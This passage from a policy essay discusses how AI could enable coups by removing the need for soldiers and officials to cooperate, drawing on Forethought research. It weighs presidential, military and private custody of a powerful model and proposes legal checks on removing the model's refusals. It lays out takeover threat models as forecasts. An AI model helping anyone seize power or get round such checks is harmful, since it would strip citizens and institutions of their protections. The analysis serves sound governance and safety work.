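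Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse, delay or leak. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this dependence would end if AI that followed the dictator's commands could perform the key functions of the state. It describes military power grabs by a country's enemies, by people at the companies that build automated forces, and by leaders already in office (a "self-coup"). *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought's Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fuller case and warns that a few company executives or government officials could end up with the capabilities needed for a coup.

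In 1950, it took a team of dozens to assemble an atomic bomb and a crew to fly it to its target, and any of them could have refused. A model that planned an operation, wrote the orders and ran the drones might need only a handful of technicians, which would leave fewer people able to refuse.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) extends the point from armies to institutions. It considers AI that improves itself so fast that its owner pulls far ahead of everyone else. It argues that checks between branches of government, companies and states work only while no one can vastly outthink and outperform the others, so a large enough lead could make those checks useless. But it also suggests that rivals might get the technology soon enough to preserve the balance, and that some advances could help defenders more than attackers.

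This argument is a forecast. No one has carried out such a coup, and it would require AI much more capable and reliable than a government could count on in 2026. Rival models are also close in capability, which makes such a coup less likely unless the state's own model pulls far ahead. But even without superintelligence, a government that used AI to do the work of half its censors or drone operators would need fewer people to cooperate.

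If the main danger of a state-held AI is misuse by the President, most of the 1946 safeguards would not prevent it, because they depend on him. He consents each year to weapons work, orders weapons delivered to the military, settles the military's appeals and appoints the general manager. After Trump v. Slaughter, he can also dismiss the commissioners.

Military custody would still leave the model within reach of an overreaching President, because he commands the armed forces and can relieve any general of his post. Officers do swear an oath to the Constitution, must refuse unlawful orders, and usually have careers that outlast any one President's term. These traditions may be a better protection than five commissioners whom the President chose last year. But they protect the country because a coup needs the help of many officers, and AI would reduce that number wherever it was kept. *The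 three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that whoever controlled a superintelligent system could subvert "any existing structure of political or military authority". On that view, a general with custody of the model would be a danger as well as the President.

Private ownership has this problem too, since the same research names company executives among the possible plotters. It is more useful to ask how many people, chosen by different authorities, must agree before the model will act against the government's own citizens. They can include commissioners if the Senate has confirmed them and the law requires their votes. They can also include members of Congress, through the waiting period, and judges, through warrants.

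The model itself might be one more obstacle, if its makers trained it to refuse plainly unlawful orders, such as one to help arrest members of Congress before a vote. But the Pentagon has complained that a model which refuses an order could lead to deaths, and a refusal that is useful against a coup may be a fault in a legitimate operation. This conflict has no clean solution, though a law can decide who may remove the refusals. It could require a vote of the commission and notice to Congress, and make secret removal a crime, as the 1946 Act made it a crime for an officer to take a bomb. A President could still order the refusals removed, but he would have to find engineers willing to do it.
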